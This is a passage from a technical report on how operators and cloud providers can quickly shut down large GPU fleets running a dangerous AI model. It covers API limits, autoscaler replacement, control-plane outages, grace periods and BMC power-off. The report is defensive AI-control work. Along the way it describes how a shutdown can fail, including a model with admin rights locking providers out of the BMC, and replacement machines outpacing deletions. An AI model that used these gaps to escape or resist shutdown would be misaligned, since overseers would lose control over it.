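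Some companies also put an approval process between their staff and the API. AWS's *EC2 Instance* describes a termination job for customers of AMS Advanced, a service in which AWS operates their infrastructure. The job requires AWS's approval, covers at most 50 instances, and skips protected instances and those in an Auto Scaling group. It is expected to take 150 minutes. A customer with 3,000 instances would need 60 jobs, which makes this route unsuitable for an emergency.

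### Replacement

Managed groups replace missing machines because a machine that disappears has usually failed. Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters, organizes machines into node pools, which are usually built on managed groups. Other cluster managers can launch machines whenever jobs are waiting. None of this software can distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a fault unless the operator changes its settings.

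If an operator on Google Cloud deletes a machine with the ordinary instance command, the machine's group launches a replacement because its target size hasn't changed. Deleting the machine through the group also lowers the target size, so the group doesn't replace it.

An active autoscaler, which adjusts the group's size to its workload, may undo even the group command. Deleting some machines raises the load on the others. Google Cloud warns that the autoscaler may then restore the group to its previous size, and advises stopping the autoscaler first.

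At AWS, replacement launches cannot outpace terminations for long, because the default limits allow instances to be terminated faster than they can be launched. But in the 100 seconds it takes to terminate 3,000 listed instances, other software in the account could launch 1,200 new ones, assuming its launches count toward the default limit. The new instances would not be on the operator's list, so the operator would need a second pass with a new list.

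Azure gives the operator no such advantage, because Microsoft sets the same limits for creating individual machines as for deleting them. In the three minutes it takes to delete 3,000 machines, a program could create another 3,000 if hardware were available. The operator could then repeat the sweep indefinitely without emptying the subscription.

One request can also launch far more machines than one request can delete. Microsoft advertises that Azure Compute Fleet can deploy up to 10,000 machines in a region with a single request. Deleting all 10,000 one by one would take 17 minutes under Microsoft Compute's limits.

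A shortage of GPUs would normally slow the replacement of terminated machines, but a shutdown frees thousands of GPUs. By default, a Google Cloud group that fails to launch a machine keeps trying until it succeeds. Pulumi's *ResizeRequest* (2026) explains that customers can also queue a request for GPUs, which Google Cloud keeps until capacity becomes available and then launches the machines automatically. A developer with a queued request for 500 machines could trigger it by terminating 3,000 others. Capacity reservations increase this risk, because they hold the freed hardware for the same customer.

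### Finding every instance

AWS lists instances separately for each account and region and splits long lists into pages, so a shutdown tool that reads only the first page will miss the rest. EC2's list can also lag slightly, so an instance launched a few seconds earlier may not appear.

Google Cloud can list a project's managed groups in every zone with one call. Google recommends a setting that returns partial results, so that a fault in one place doesn't make the whole call fail. A tool that uses this setting has to check for warnings and treat a missing zone as unknown, not empty.

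The tool needs to list individual machines as well as groups, because some machines outlive the object that created them. Abandoned machines on Google Cloud are one example. Another is Azure Compute Fleet's "launch mode", which Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes as deploying the machines and then deleting the fleet request. An operator who looked only for fleet requests would miss these machines while they were still running.

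List requests have their own rate limits, and monitoring software in the same account may already have reached them. Microsoft's sample Azure error from 2018 shows a caller that made 1,238 requests of a resource-intensive read type when the limit was 300, and had to wait 20 minutes before trying again. Under the newer limits, callers can try again after a minute, and can list machines with a burst of 900 requests and then 300 a minute.

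Capacity reservations provide an independent check on a shutdown. If a customer has reserved 3,000 machines and the provider shows only 2,998 as available afterward, two may still be running, perhaps in another account that shares the reservation. This check misses machines launched outside any reservation.

### The order of commands

The operator should block new launches first, then set group sizes to zero, and then terminate whatever remains:

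```
shut_down(accounts, regions):
    in each account:
        deny launches to everyone except the shutdown tool

    in each account and region, in parallel:
        cancel queued requests for capacity
        stop autoscalers and cluster managers
        set the size of every managed group to zero

        repeat:
            remaining = every instance not yet deleted
            targets = remaining, minus any already shutting down
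            for each small batch of targets:
                terminate the batch
                if over the rate limit: wait, then retry
                if an entry is invalid: remove it, then retry
                if an entry is protected:
                    retry the others without it
                    remove its protection, then terminate it
        until remaining is empty and the list covers every zone

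    after 30 minutes, in each account and region:
        list all instances again and terminate any still running
        compare the result with capacity reservations
        report any difference to a person
```

The first steps need few calls, since 3,000 machines can fit into three to five full groups, and setting a group's size to zero also starts deleting its members. An operator who already knows which machines are running a dangerous model can terminate them at the same time instead of waiting. This helps even if a group replaces some of them, because a new machine has to start up and load the model before it can do anything.

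An operator who denies launch permission still needs the group commands. An AWS customer can set a policy that denies launches to every user in an account, but the policy does not apply to the special roles that AWS's own services use. Auto Scaling launches machines under one of these roles, so the operator also has to suspend launches in each group or set its size to zero. On Google Cloud, the shutdown tool has to keep permission to create instances to be able to remove deletion protection.

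The 30-minute wait before the last check comes from an optional Azure feature called resilient create. If a new machine in a scale set fails to start in time, Azure deletes it and launches another under a different name and ID. Microsoft says this can continue for up to 30 minutes, and that turning the feature off doesn't cancel retries already in progress. Checking the original list of names would miss a machine launched this way, so the last check has to use a new list.

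## Regional control-plane capacity

A provider can accept a termination request before the instance stops. Accepting the request creates a job for the region's control plane, which all customers in the region share. The job normally takes seconds, but during an outage it can take hours, and the instance may keep computing until the job finishes.

### From accepted request to stopped machine

Termination is asynchronous, so the API replies before the control plane does the work. AWS's *REL05-BP02 Throttle requests* recommends this design for services that can tolerate a delay, because queuing requests lets a service answer quickly and accept larger bursts.

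AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a report on a major outage, names two of the internal systems involved. DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) manages the physical servers that host EC2 instances. Network Manager sends network settings to instances and network equipment. The report doesn't list the steps of a termination, but together with AWS's customer documentation it suggests this sequence:

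1. The EC2 API checks the request and changes the instance's state to "shutting-down".
2. The control plane passes the job to the DWFM server responsible for the host.
3. The host shuts the instance down.
4. Network Manager removes the instance from the network settings of other machines.
5. Other services delete or detach its disks and release the hardware.

Only the first three steps have to happen before the machine stops. During the outage, Network Manager built up a backlog of updates that included instances already terminated, so network clean-up can evidently come later. Slow clean-up may delay the check against capacity reservations if the provider doesn't count the hardware as available until the clean-up finishes. Billing doesn't hold up the shutdown, since AWS stops charging at the first step.

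The second step depends on a lease, a temporary record that a particular DWFM server is in charge of a host. To keep the lease, DWFM has to check the host's state every few minutes. If the lease expires, the host needs a new one before its instances can change state.

### How a backlog grows

If *λ* jobs arrive per second and the control plane completes *μ* per second, the queue grows by *λ* − *μ* jobs each second. Once new jobs stop arriving, a queue of *Q* jobs takes *Q*/*μ* seconds to clear.

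Splitting a fleet among accounts gets the requests accepted sooner but can move the wait to the control plane. Suppose that a developer has 60,000 instances in one AWS region, divided equally among 20 accounts. Under the default limits, the accounts can together terminate 20,000 instances at once and then 400 a second, so the API accepts the last request after 100 seconds. If the control plane can process 200 terminations a second, a hypothetical figure, the queue develops as follows:

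| Time since the order | Accepted | Completed | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 50 seconds | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 seconds | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 200 seconds | 60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 300 seconds | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

The shutdown takes 300 seconds, three times as long as the API limits alone would require. More accounts wouldn't shorten it, but dividing the fleet between two regions with the same capacity would halve it.

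If the control plane handles requests in order of arrival, an urgent termination in the first burst of 20,000 may wait up to 100 seconds. An operator who knows which 1,000 machines are running a dangerous model should therefore send those requests first and briefly hold back the others. At 200 requests a second, the control plane would finish the urgent ones in five seconds.

A region's real capacity could be far above or below 200 a second. The AWS and Google incident reports discussed below don't give a figure.

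### Retries and congestive collapse

Programs usually retry a request if they receive no answer in time. If the cause is overload, the retries make it worse. In the example above, the control plane has completed 12,000 of the first 20,000 terminations after 60 seconds. If an internal component then resends the other 8,000, and each copy takes as much work as the original, this adds 40 seconds of work. Retries also multiply when one service calls another. If each of three services in a chain makes up to three attempts, one request can become 27 by the end of the chain.

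The usual remedy is exponential backoff, which doubles the maximum wait after each failure. Jitter makes the wait random so that callers don't all return together. A common version is:

wait before retry *n* = random time between 0 and min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)

With a base of one second and *n* starting at 0, the first retry comes within one second, the second within two and the sixth within 32. If 3,000 callers fail at the same moment and use the same fixed delays, they all retry together. With jitter, their sixth retries arrive at an average of about 94 a second.

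A 60-second cap on the wait between retries can delay an emergency shutdown by up to a minute after the control plane recovers. A ten-second cap cuts the average delay from about 30 seconds to five, and a single shutdown tool sending batches adds little load by retrying that often.

An overloaded system can also fall into congestive collapse, in which it is busy but completes almost no useful work. Suppose 60,000 hosts need new leases, the host manager can set up 100 a second, and each attempt expires after five minutes. Only 30,000 succeed in time. The others expire and return to the queue, while the first leases start to need renewal. If the manager also works on expired attempts, it may never catch up. Engineers then have to reduce the incoming work or empty the queue.

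### The AWS outage of October 2025

A collapse of this kind happened in us-east-1, AWS's northern Virginia region. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, a software fault deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service. DWFM could not complete its checks on hosts without DynamoDB, so its leases began to expire.

AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and DWFM began setting up new leases across the region. It had so many hosts to process that attempts timed out before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM servers, which cleared their queues. All hosts had leases again at 5:28 a.m., three hours after AWS repaired the original fault and five hours and 40 minutes after the outage began.

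Network Manager then had its own backlog, which delayed network updates until 10:36 a.m. AWS started to relax its emergency request limits at 11:23 a.m., and the EC2 API was back to normal at 1:50 p.m.

Instances launched before the outage stayed healthy during it. AWS did not report whether termination calls worked, but it did report higher error rates for the EC2 API. A termination is a state change, so terminations on hosts without a lease probably had to wait, in the worst case until 5:28 a.m. The network backlog included instances terminated during the outage, so some terminations did go through. Because the leases expired gradually, a termination order sent in the first few minutes would have had the best chance.

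Terminations did work later in the morning. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks triggered the termination of instances behind Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. But AWS's emergency limits were still in force, and it's unclear from the report whether they applied to terminations. Customers may not have been able to terminate instances at the default rate of 20 a second until the afternoon.

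The outage also affected the tools an operator would use to send the termination order or ask for help. The service that issues temporary AWS credentials had errors until 1:19 a.m. and again later in the morning. Many users could not sign in to the web console until 1:25 a.m., and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. A developer who planned to contact AWS support if the API failed would have lost access to both at once.

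### Google Cloud's outages of May and June 2025

In May 2025, unfinished terminations overloaded part of Google Cloud's control plane. The company's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a faulty configuration change that affected Spot VMs, discounted machines that Google can reclaim when it needs the capacity. The machines started to terminate but could not finish, and the backlog slowed creation, modification and deletion of all types of virtual machine in Iowa and northern Virginia.

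The incident began at 8:23 p.m. Pacific time on May 19. At its peak, around 3:40 a.m., the median operation took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours instead of minutes. Google finished reversing the change at 3:55 a.m., and operation times were normal by 5:15. Running machines were unaffected. Deletion still worked in the two regions, but slowly, and some Spot VMs remained stuck. Google didn't charge for the stuck machines, and it didn't state in its report whether they were still running customers' programs.

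This is the closest public example of what a mass termination might do to a control plane, but the backlog came from a fault that prevented terminations from finishing, so it doesn't show that a healthy control plane would struggle with the same number of requests.

The outage on June 12 blocked requests at an earlier stage. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), attributes it to Service Control, the system that checks whether each API request is authorized and within its quota. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly because new code could not handle the blank fields.

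Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, the restarting servers overloaded the database that held the policies, because Service Control had no randomized exponential backoff. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, Google's report said the fault did not directly affect existing infrastructure resources. The report says more API requests failed with error 503 but doesn't mention terminations separately. Since Service Control checks every request, it probably rejected deletions too. Spreading a fleet over several regions would have given no protection, because the fault reached all of them at once.

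Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. This would help an operator delete machines during a similar fault, but it could also help a hostile program launch new ones if the failed check was enforcing the quota.

### Incidents in 2026

On February 2, 2026, an automated Azure security policy blocked access to files that Azure needs to set up and manage virtual machines. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports failures in several regions from 18:03 UTC until about 00:30. Microsoft's notice to customers, as recorded in IsDown's *Virtual Machine service management issues* (2026), listed deleting, starting and stopping among the operations returning errors. Microsoft's later review doesn't list any loss of machines already running.

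The repair caused a second failure when delayed jobs resumed together and overloaded the service behind managed identities, which Azure programs use to sign in without a stored password. Retries added to the load in the East US region, and automatic routing sent some of them to West US, which became overloaded too. Microsoft added servers twice, but the retries still exceeded capacity. At 03:55 UTC it began removing all traffic so that the servers could recover, and from 04:25 it gradually let requests back in. The service returned to normal at 06:05, after six hours.

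During those hours, a shutdown tool that relied on a managed identity might have been unable to sign in, even though other customers could delete machines. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the tool a second type of credential and testing both.

On August 20, maintenance on a fiber-optic cable reduced network capacity between Google's data centers in Oregon. Google Cloud (2026) reports errors and delays in the control plane and the data plane from 8:00 to 10:22 a.m. Pacific time. The affected services included the one that manages users' permissions. Google doesn't say whether any running machines stopped or whether customers could delete machines.

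An Azure incident on September 30 shows how a control plane can receive a surge of requests when it is already processing each one more slowly, although it affected network gateways rather than virtual machines. According to the September reviews in Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), an earlier change had slowed each configuration job, and then many delayed gateway updates resumed within a short period. Management operations failed intermittently in more than 30 regions over almost six hours. Microsoft's existing limits did not protect critical requests well enough, and the company expects to finish improving them in June 2027.

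AWS had trouble with EC2 in Oregon on November 6. In its first notices, collected in outages.live's *AWS* (2026), AWS reported only failed launches. Supabase, which hosts databases on EC2, told customers in *Increased Errors with Project Lifecycle Operations in US-West-2* that running projects were healthy but restarts, resizes and other operations might fail. Neither company mentioned terminations.

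Less severe failures may never get a detailed public report. AWS commits to publishing one only for issues with broad and significant customer impact, such as the failure of a significant percentage of control-plane API calls. A fault that blocked one developer's terminations for an hour might not qualify for one.

### Static stability

Running machines survived these control-plane failures partly because of static stability, the rule that the data plane keeps working without the control plane. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains that each EC2 host has local access to everything it needs to route an instance's network traffic. If the control plane fails, the host may not receive updates about a new instance or a changed firewall rule, but existing traffic continues.

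An operator who cannot terminate a fleet might try to isolate it by changing its firewall rules, but this can fail for the same reason. The change also has to reach the hosts through the control plane, so during a control-plane failure the old rules may stay in force and the fleet may keep its network access.

AWS also tries to confine failures to one zone. It updates EC2's software in different zones on different days, so a bad update should affect only one zone at a time. If a fleet were spread evenly over three zones, such an update might leave the operator unable to terminate a third of the machines while the rest terminate normally.

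Some requests can get around a faulty zone if the sender retries them. If a request passes through two regional services, and each picks one of three zones at random, it has a 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, chance of avoiding the faulty zone. With independent random choices each time, it needs 2.25 attempts on average. Retrying doesn't help if the fault is in the system that manages the instance's own host, because the instance can't move to another zone to be terminated.

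An emergency shutdown depends on the control plane, which AWS designs to a lower availability target than the data plane. Developers can write their software so that work stops when its controller becomes unavailable, but EC2 doesn't do this for them.

### The provider's own route

Providers themselves can also stop a customer's machines. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* says Google may suspend a project that breaks its terms if the owner does not fix the violation, and suspension shuts down the project's workloads. Suspending a billing account suspends all the resources attached to it, so one suspension can cover several projects.

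A mistaken suspension gives some idea of the speed. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, lost all its Google Cloud instances on May 19, 2026, when an automated Google system suspended its account along with many others. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) puts the suspension at 22:20 UTC, although Railway's first alarm came at 22:10 and its staff had identified the suspension as the cause by 22:19. All the instances were already stopped when Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

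The shutdown therefore took at most about 20 minutes, and possibly much less. Railway's dashboard was returning errors by 22:11, but that doesn't prove the machines had stopped by then, because the suspension also affected the network. The company doesn't say how many instances it had, so the case gives no rate to apply to a GPU fleet.

Railway filed an urgent ticket and contacted its Google account manager at 22:22, and regained access to the account seven minutes later. A developer requesting an emergency shutdown might get an equally fast response, but shutdown is a different action. Google also had to restore disks, networking and machines separately. The disks were all ready at 23:54, and the first instances began to recover at 01:30.

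The disks survived, which matters if a developer has a legal duty to preserve a model's weights and logs. But a suspended customer loses access to the project and may be unable to check what is still running. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension. Suspension by Google also does not shut down machines elsewhere. Railway's workloads on AWS and on its own hardware kept running, although users could no longer reach them once stored network routes expired.

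Google's engineers can also shut down hardware directly. In July 2026, a cooling failure at a data center in the Netherlands threatened equipment that ran VMware software and other services. Google Cloud (2026) reports high-temperature alerts on network switches at 17:05 Pacific time. Engineers began shutting down servers and network devices for the VMware service at 19:00, and all the devices they could reach were off at 19:55.

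The 55 minutes covered equipment for 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers, but Google gives no count of servers. The figure is a poor guide to the fastest possible shutdown, because Google was trying to protect customers' data as well as the equipment. The shutdown started after a delay of almost two hours, and Google has since been working on triggering such shutdowns automatically.

Cutting power may stop workloads only temporarily. After a power failure at an Azure data center in West US on February 7, 2026, automated systems worked to return hosts to service so that customers' workloads could resume. A provider that cut power to stop a dangerous model would also have to prevent the machines from restarting it when power returned.

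Google's suspension guidelines don't set a deadline for stopping workloads, describe the internal commands or approvals involved, or specify whether a customer's API limits apply. Those limits probably don't apply, because Google carries out a suspension itself rather than through customer requests. Regional capacity could still limit the speed if Google sends the stop orders through the same host managers.

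AWS's 2025 report shows that its engineers can restrict incoming requests across a region. In principle, they could hold back other customers' launches to free capacity for an urgent shutdown. The report doesn't say whether AWS has a procedure for this or can prioritize one customer's terminations.

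## Stopping virtual and bare-metal machines at the host

After a stop command passes through the control plane's queue, it reaches the server that has to carry it out. The provider's host agent software receives the command on a host with virtual machines, while separate hardware receives it on a bare-metal server. By default, the provider first asks the operating system to shut down, and cuts the machine off only if it is still running after a grace period of several minutes. A forced stop skips this wait but loses any unsaved data.

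### Stopping a virtual machine step by step

The large providers don't publish their host agents, but open-source software does the same job. QEMU runs each virtual machine as an ordinary process on a Linux host. A program called libvirt manages those processes, and administrators control it with the command-line tool virsh. It has one command for each kind of stop:

```
virsh shutdown gpu-vm-01    # ask the operating system to shut down
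virsh destroy gpu-vm-01     # end the machine immediately
```

Despite its name, `destroy` deletes nothing, and the administrator can start the machine again later. An ordinary stop with a grace period works like this:

1. The host sends a shutdown signal, usually the same ACPI event that a computer produces when someone presses its power button. Red Hat's *Shutting off, Shutting down, Rebooting, and Forcing a Shutdown* also lists a mode that sends the request to an agent program inside the virtual machine.
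2. The operating system stops its programs. On most Linux systems, a program called systemd asks each service to exit and, by default, kills it after 90 seconds if it hasn't. An AI job normally ends at this step, so the accelerators may be idle well before the machine is off.
3. The operating system writes its cached data to disk and switches the virtual machine off.
4. If the machine is still running when the grace period ends, the host kills the QEMU process. The virtual processors stop at once and can't send the GPUs any more work.
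5. The host's Linux kernel takes back the GPUs, blocks their access to the machine's memory and resets them. The reset ends any calculation still in progress.

The `shutdown` command covers only the first three steps. If the machine doesn't respond, it keeps running, as IBM's *Terminating a virtual server* points out. A host agent therefore needs its own timer and has to use something like `destroy` when time runs out.

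Red Hat's *Forcing a Guest Virtual Machine to Stop* describes libvirt's `destroy` command as immediate and warns that it can corrupt file systems. In a thread on libvirt's mailing list (Lentes 2020, *what does "virsh destroy" really ?*), one reply compared the command to pulling the power on a physical machine. Another explained that libvirt tells QEMU to quit, then sends SIGTERM, which asks the process to exit, and finally SIGKILL, which the process cannot block. In 2012 libvirt waited 1.6 seconds between the two signals (Stump 2012, *qemu*). A second patch in the same series (libvirt, *qemu*) proposed a longer wait, so the figure may be higher today.

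The command's `--graceful` option lets QEMU finish pending disk operations but doesn't let the virtual machine's operating system shut down, as Berrange (2017) explains in *libvirt virDomainDestroy*. It also removes the final SIGKILL, so a frozen QEMU process can survive. A Red Hat bug report describes a test in which the tester froze QEMU and then ran `virsh destroy --graceful`. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 returned an error, but version 8 reported the machine as destroyed and listed it as "shut off". Version 8 was probably wrong, because a frozen process can't act on SIGTERM. The virtual processors were frozen too, but they could have continued if anyone had resumed the process. An emergency tool should therefore use `destroy` without `--graceful`.

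### Grace periods at the three providers

The default grace periods range from two minutes at Google Cloud to five at Azure. AWS doesn't publish one.

| Provider | Default grace period | How to skip it | When to choose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Unpublished, apparently a few minutes | `--skip-os-shutdown`, for stopping or terminating | In the request |
| Azure | 5 minutes | `skipShutdown` for powering off, `forceDeletion` for deleting | In the request |
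| Google Cloud | 2 minutes, or 30 seconds for Spot VMs | `--skip-guest-os-shutdown` | When creating the instance, or while it is stopped |
| Google Cloud, with the optional graceful shutdown | Up to 6 hours before the normal grace period | `--no-graceful-shutdown` skips only the added time | In the request |

The grace periods run in parallel, so unlike a rate limit they don't grow with the fleet. However, a large fleet will almost certainly contain a machine that uses all the time available. If each machine has a probability *p* of hanging during shutdown, the chance that none of *N* machines hangs is:

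(1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of 12,500 instances independently has a 0.1 percent chance of hanging during shutdown, the chance that none hangs is about four in a million, and the operator should expect 12 or 13 to hang. A shutdown plan should therefore allow for the full grace period, even if most machines shut down within seconds.

#### AWS

According to AWS, a termination request sends the power-button event to the operating system, and customers cannot set a time limit for the shutdown. The manual for the command-line tool says only that AWS will try to terminate the instance forcibly "after a short while", but AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance termination issues* says that EC2 treats an instance as stuck, and forces it off, after several hours in the "shutting-down" state.

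In the AWS re:Post question *How does AWS know whether an EC2 instance rebooted "cleanly"?*, one user with a custom version of Linux reports that EC2 reset the instance about four minutes after a reboot request. Terminations may use a different timer.

Customers have been able to skip the wait since July 2025. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025) recommends this for cases such as clusters that keep a copy of their data elsewhere. A month later, AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances* (2025) introduced a second option, `--force`, for stuck instances. It sounds faster but still begins with an ordinary shutdown, so on a healthy machine it saves no time. The operator can combine the two:

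```
aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids <list> \
    --force --skip-os-shutdown
```

Including both options in the first request is safer than adding them later, because AWS's documentation is inconsistent about instances that are already shutting down. *Methods for terminating an instance* recommends `--force` for an instance stuck in the "shutting-down" state, but according to the AWS troubleshooting guide, the command-line tool can't force a termination in that state. A developer can test which is right in a drill. Neither option overrides termination protection.

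#### Azure

Azure's hypervisor sends a shutdown signal to hv_utils, a Linux kernel driver, which starts the same process as typing `shutdown now`. Microsoft's *Linux and Graceful Shutdowns* explains that Azure waits five minutes and then powers the machine off. The post is old, and Azure may have changed the wait.

Microsoft added a faster way to power off Azure virtual machines in 2019. *Azure Virtual Machine PowerOff now available with fast shutdown* (2019) describes it as useful when the customer can ignore the risk of losing or corrupting data. The option is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Virtual Machines*, so a script gets the ordinary shutdown unless it sets `skipShutdown=true`. Microsoft notes that the scale-set version of the call accepts the same option and can power off many machines at once.

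Force delete removes a machine as fast as possible by skipping the ordinary shutdown and part of the clean-up. Microsoft's *Delete a VM and attached resources* advises against it if the customer wants to reuse the machine's virtual disks. An operator who needs the disks as evidence should use the fast power-off instead and delete the machines later.

#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* gives the most precise account of the three. Google Cloud sends a "soft off" signal and gives the operating system up to 120 seconds to shut down, or 30 for Spot VMs. It then sends a "mechanical off" signal and finishes the stop or deletion within a few seconds.

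An operator who wants to skip the 120 seconds in an emergency has to prepare in advance, because Google Cloud's *Decrease Compute Engine instances shutdown time* states that customers can change the setting only when they create an instance or while it is stopped. A developer who wants fast shutdowns has to put the setting in the template from which the fleet launches. Machines that are already running would first have to be stopped and restarted.

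The setting can also shorten the wait for other machines, because each slow shutdown takes up one of the project's 500 slots for concurrent operations. If 3,000 machines each take the full 120 seconds, the last ones are off after 720 seconds. If the setting cuts each operation to a hypothetical 10 seconds, all 3,000 are off after 60 seconds.

Without the setting, an operator can use the reset command, which wipes a machine's memory and restarts it immediately without a shutdown signal. This ends the running job, but the operator then has to delete the machine before it reloads the model, so each machine requires two requests.

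Google Cloud also has a setting called graceful shutdown, off by default, that adds between one second and six hours before the soft-off signal. If a developer sets it to six hours so that long jobs can finish, a deleted machine can keep computing for all six hours in a state called PENDING_STOP. The operator can skip this period with `--no-graceful-shutdown`, an option in Google Cloud's *gcloud compute instances delete*, or use the option in a second request to cut short a shutdown already in progress. But in certain cases this doesn't work for members of managed groups, according to Google Cloud's *About graceful shutdown*. The same guide limits graceful shutdowns to 8,000 instances at a time per project and region, too few for a fleet of 12,500. A developer who wants to stop a fleet quickly should leave the setting off.

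### Bare-metal servers

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor to stop the customer's operating system, so the provider has to switch off the physical server. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own processor and network connection. It runs on standby power and keeps working when the main operating system has crashed or the server is off.

Administrators send commands to a BMC using one of two standards. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) dates from 1998. Its successor, Redfish, uses ordinary web requests. Both distinguish between a soft stop and a forced power-off:

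| Action | IPMI, with the ipmitool program | Redfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operating system to shut down | `chassis power soft` | `GracefulShutdown` |
| Cut the power | `chassis power off` | `ForceOff` |
| Check whether the server is off | `chassis power status` | `PowerState` |

A soft stop sends a bare-metal machine the same power-button event that a virtual machine gets, and can fail for the same reasons. A forced power-off bypasses the operating system and cuts power to the processors and memory within seconds. In an ordinary GPU server, it also cuts power to the GPUs.

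Oracle's cloud, which rents out bare-metal GPU servers, offers both options. Its soft stop gives the operating system 15 minutes to shut down before cutting the power, more than seven times Google Cloud's default. Its plain stop command cuts the power immediately. A shutdown tool for Oracle should use the plain command, because with the soft stop a single hung server would add 15 minutes to the shutdown.

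AWS controls its bare-metal servers through Nitro Cards. AWS says its x86 (Intel and AMD) bare-metal instances "don't support cooperative shutdown", so terminating one is apparently always a forced stop. This makes little difference to GPU fleets at AWS, because the main AI hardware listed in *Capacity Blocks for ML* includes no machines with "metal" in their names, the label AWS gives its bare-metal types.

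Customers of a public cloud normally have no access to the BMC and have to stop machines through the provider's API. The provider also has to keep customers' software away from the BMC, because on many servers a program with administrator rights can reach it from inside the machine and change its password or network address. If a dangerous model gained those rights and the provider hadn't blocked this path, the model could lock the provider out of the remote power switch, and the provider would have to cut the power at the rack.

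#### Commanding thousands of controllers

Each server has its own BMC, so the number of servers that a provider can switch off at once depends on its management network and on the program that sends the commands. If a command takes *s* seconds and the program handles *W* servers at a time, the drain time for *N* servers is:

*N* × *s* / *W*

If, hypothetically, each command takes two seconds and the provider handles 100 servers at a time, stopping 12,500 servers takes 250 seconds. Handling 1,000 at a time cuts this to 25 seconds.

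Unreachable BMCs slow the program down because it has to wait for each one to time out. If 1 percent of the BMCs don't answer and the program waits 30 seconds for each, the drain time rises from 250 seconds to 285. It rises to 360 if the program tries each of them three times before moving on. The program can avoid most of this delay by retrying the failures only after it has switched off the other machines.

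The program should also read back the power state, because a BMC can accept a command but fail to carry it out. If a server stays on or can't be reached, the provider can send a technician or, if the rack has a remotely controlled power strip, switch off the server's outlet.

### Rack-scale systems

Some newer systems link all the machines in a rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through a network called NVLink, which lets each GPU read the others' memory. The GPUs sit in 18 trays of four. Each tray runs its own operating system, and customers rent each tray as one instance. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs fills 25,000 trays in about 1,389 racks.

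Stopping one tray usually crashes any job that spans the rack, because the other trays lose access to its GPUs' memory. An operator could interrupt a large training run by stopping one tray in each rack, which would take 1,389 terminations instead of 25,000. One AWS account's initial burst of 1,000 would cover most of those. The interruption may be brief, since many training systems restart automatically on the remaining machines. The operator would still have to stop the other 17 trays in each rack, and could use the interruption to do so.

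A provider could also switch off the trays that contain the NVLink switches. The GPUs would lose their fast connection to each other, which would disrupt a model too large for one GPU, but each GPU could still compute on its own.

Cutting power to a whole rack stops every tray at once, but the provider can do this safely only if one customer has the entire rack. AWS calls its rack-scale systems UltraServers, and each one reserved in advance corresponds to one reservation, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Shutting down a reserved UltraServer would therefore not affect other customers' machines.

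Rack-scale systems also need controls that connect computing to power and cooling, mainly because their liquid cooling can leak. NVIDIA (2026) describes Mission Control, software that coordinates the response to a leak. Depending on the owner's settings, it may stop jobs, isolate machines, switch off power circuits and close cooling valves. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page lists ready-made policies for a device, a rack, a row, a room and a building. An operator could presumably use the same controls to shut down a room for another reason, though NVIDIA doesn't describe this and gives no response times.

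Switching off many racks together also removes a large load from the power supply. At roughly 120 kilowatts per rack, 1,389 racks draw about 167 megawatts. A provider might prefer to spread the power cuts over a minute or so. It can't count on the load always dropping that gradually, since a crash in a large training job also removes much of it at once.

### Machines that don't stop

A virtual machine can keep running when its host agent has crashed, because QEMU and similar programs don't need the agent once the machine has started. The stop command then has no effect until someone restarts the agent. The provider can instead power off the host through its BMC. This ends every virtual machine on the host, but an instance with eight GPUs usually fills the server, so other customers are unlikely to be affected.

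Customers can't stop a machine at the host themselves, and may have to wait for AWS to do it. If an instance stays in the "shutting-down" state for more than a few minutes, AWS says the likely cause is either shutdown scripts that are still running or a problem with the host. It advises customers to try a forced termination first. If the instance is still stuck after several hours, it tells them to post a request on a public help forum or, if they have a support plan, open a support case. Thirteen stuck instances with eight GPUs each have 104 GPUs, enough to run several copies of a large model for those hours. A developer who needs a faster response has to arrange it with AWS in advance.

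If the host is faulty, a successful forced termination may still leave some doubt about whether the hardware has stopped. AWS presents forced termination as a way for customers to recover quotas and network addresses held by stuck instances. It could release both in its records without reaching the host, and the announcement doesn't state whether AWS first confirms that the hardware has stopped.

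Google Cloud puts an instance in the REPAIRING state when the instance has an internal error or its host is unavailable. After the repair, the instance returns to its earlier state and may restart automatically. Google Cloud says the customer can prevent the restart by stopping the instance during the repair. A shutdown tool that looks only for RUNNING instances would miss instances under repair, which could start computing again after the operator believed the fleet was off.

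Google Cloud's 120-second limit may also not apply if the shutdown starts inside the machine. Google Cloud's *Run shutdown scripts* recommends shutting down this way when scripts need more time, because the instance then stays in the STOPPING state until they finish. A script that never finished could apparently keep the machine on indefinitely. An operator should therefore send the stop order through the API, even if sending a command from inside the machines would be quicker.

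### Cleaning the hardware for the next customer

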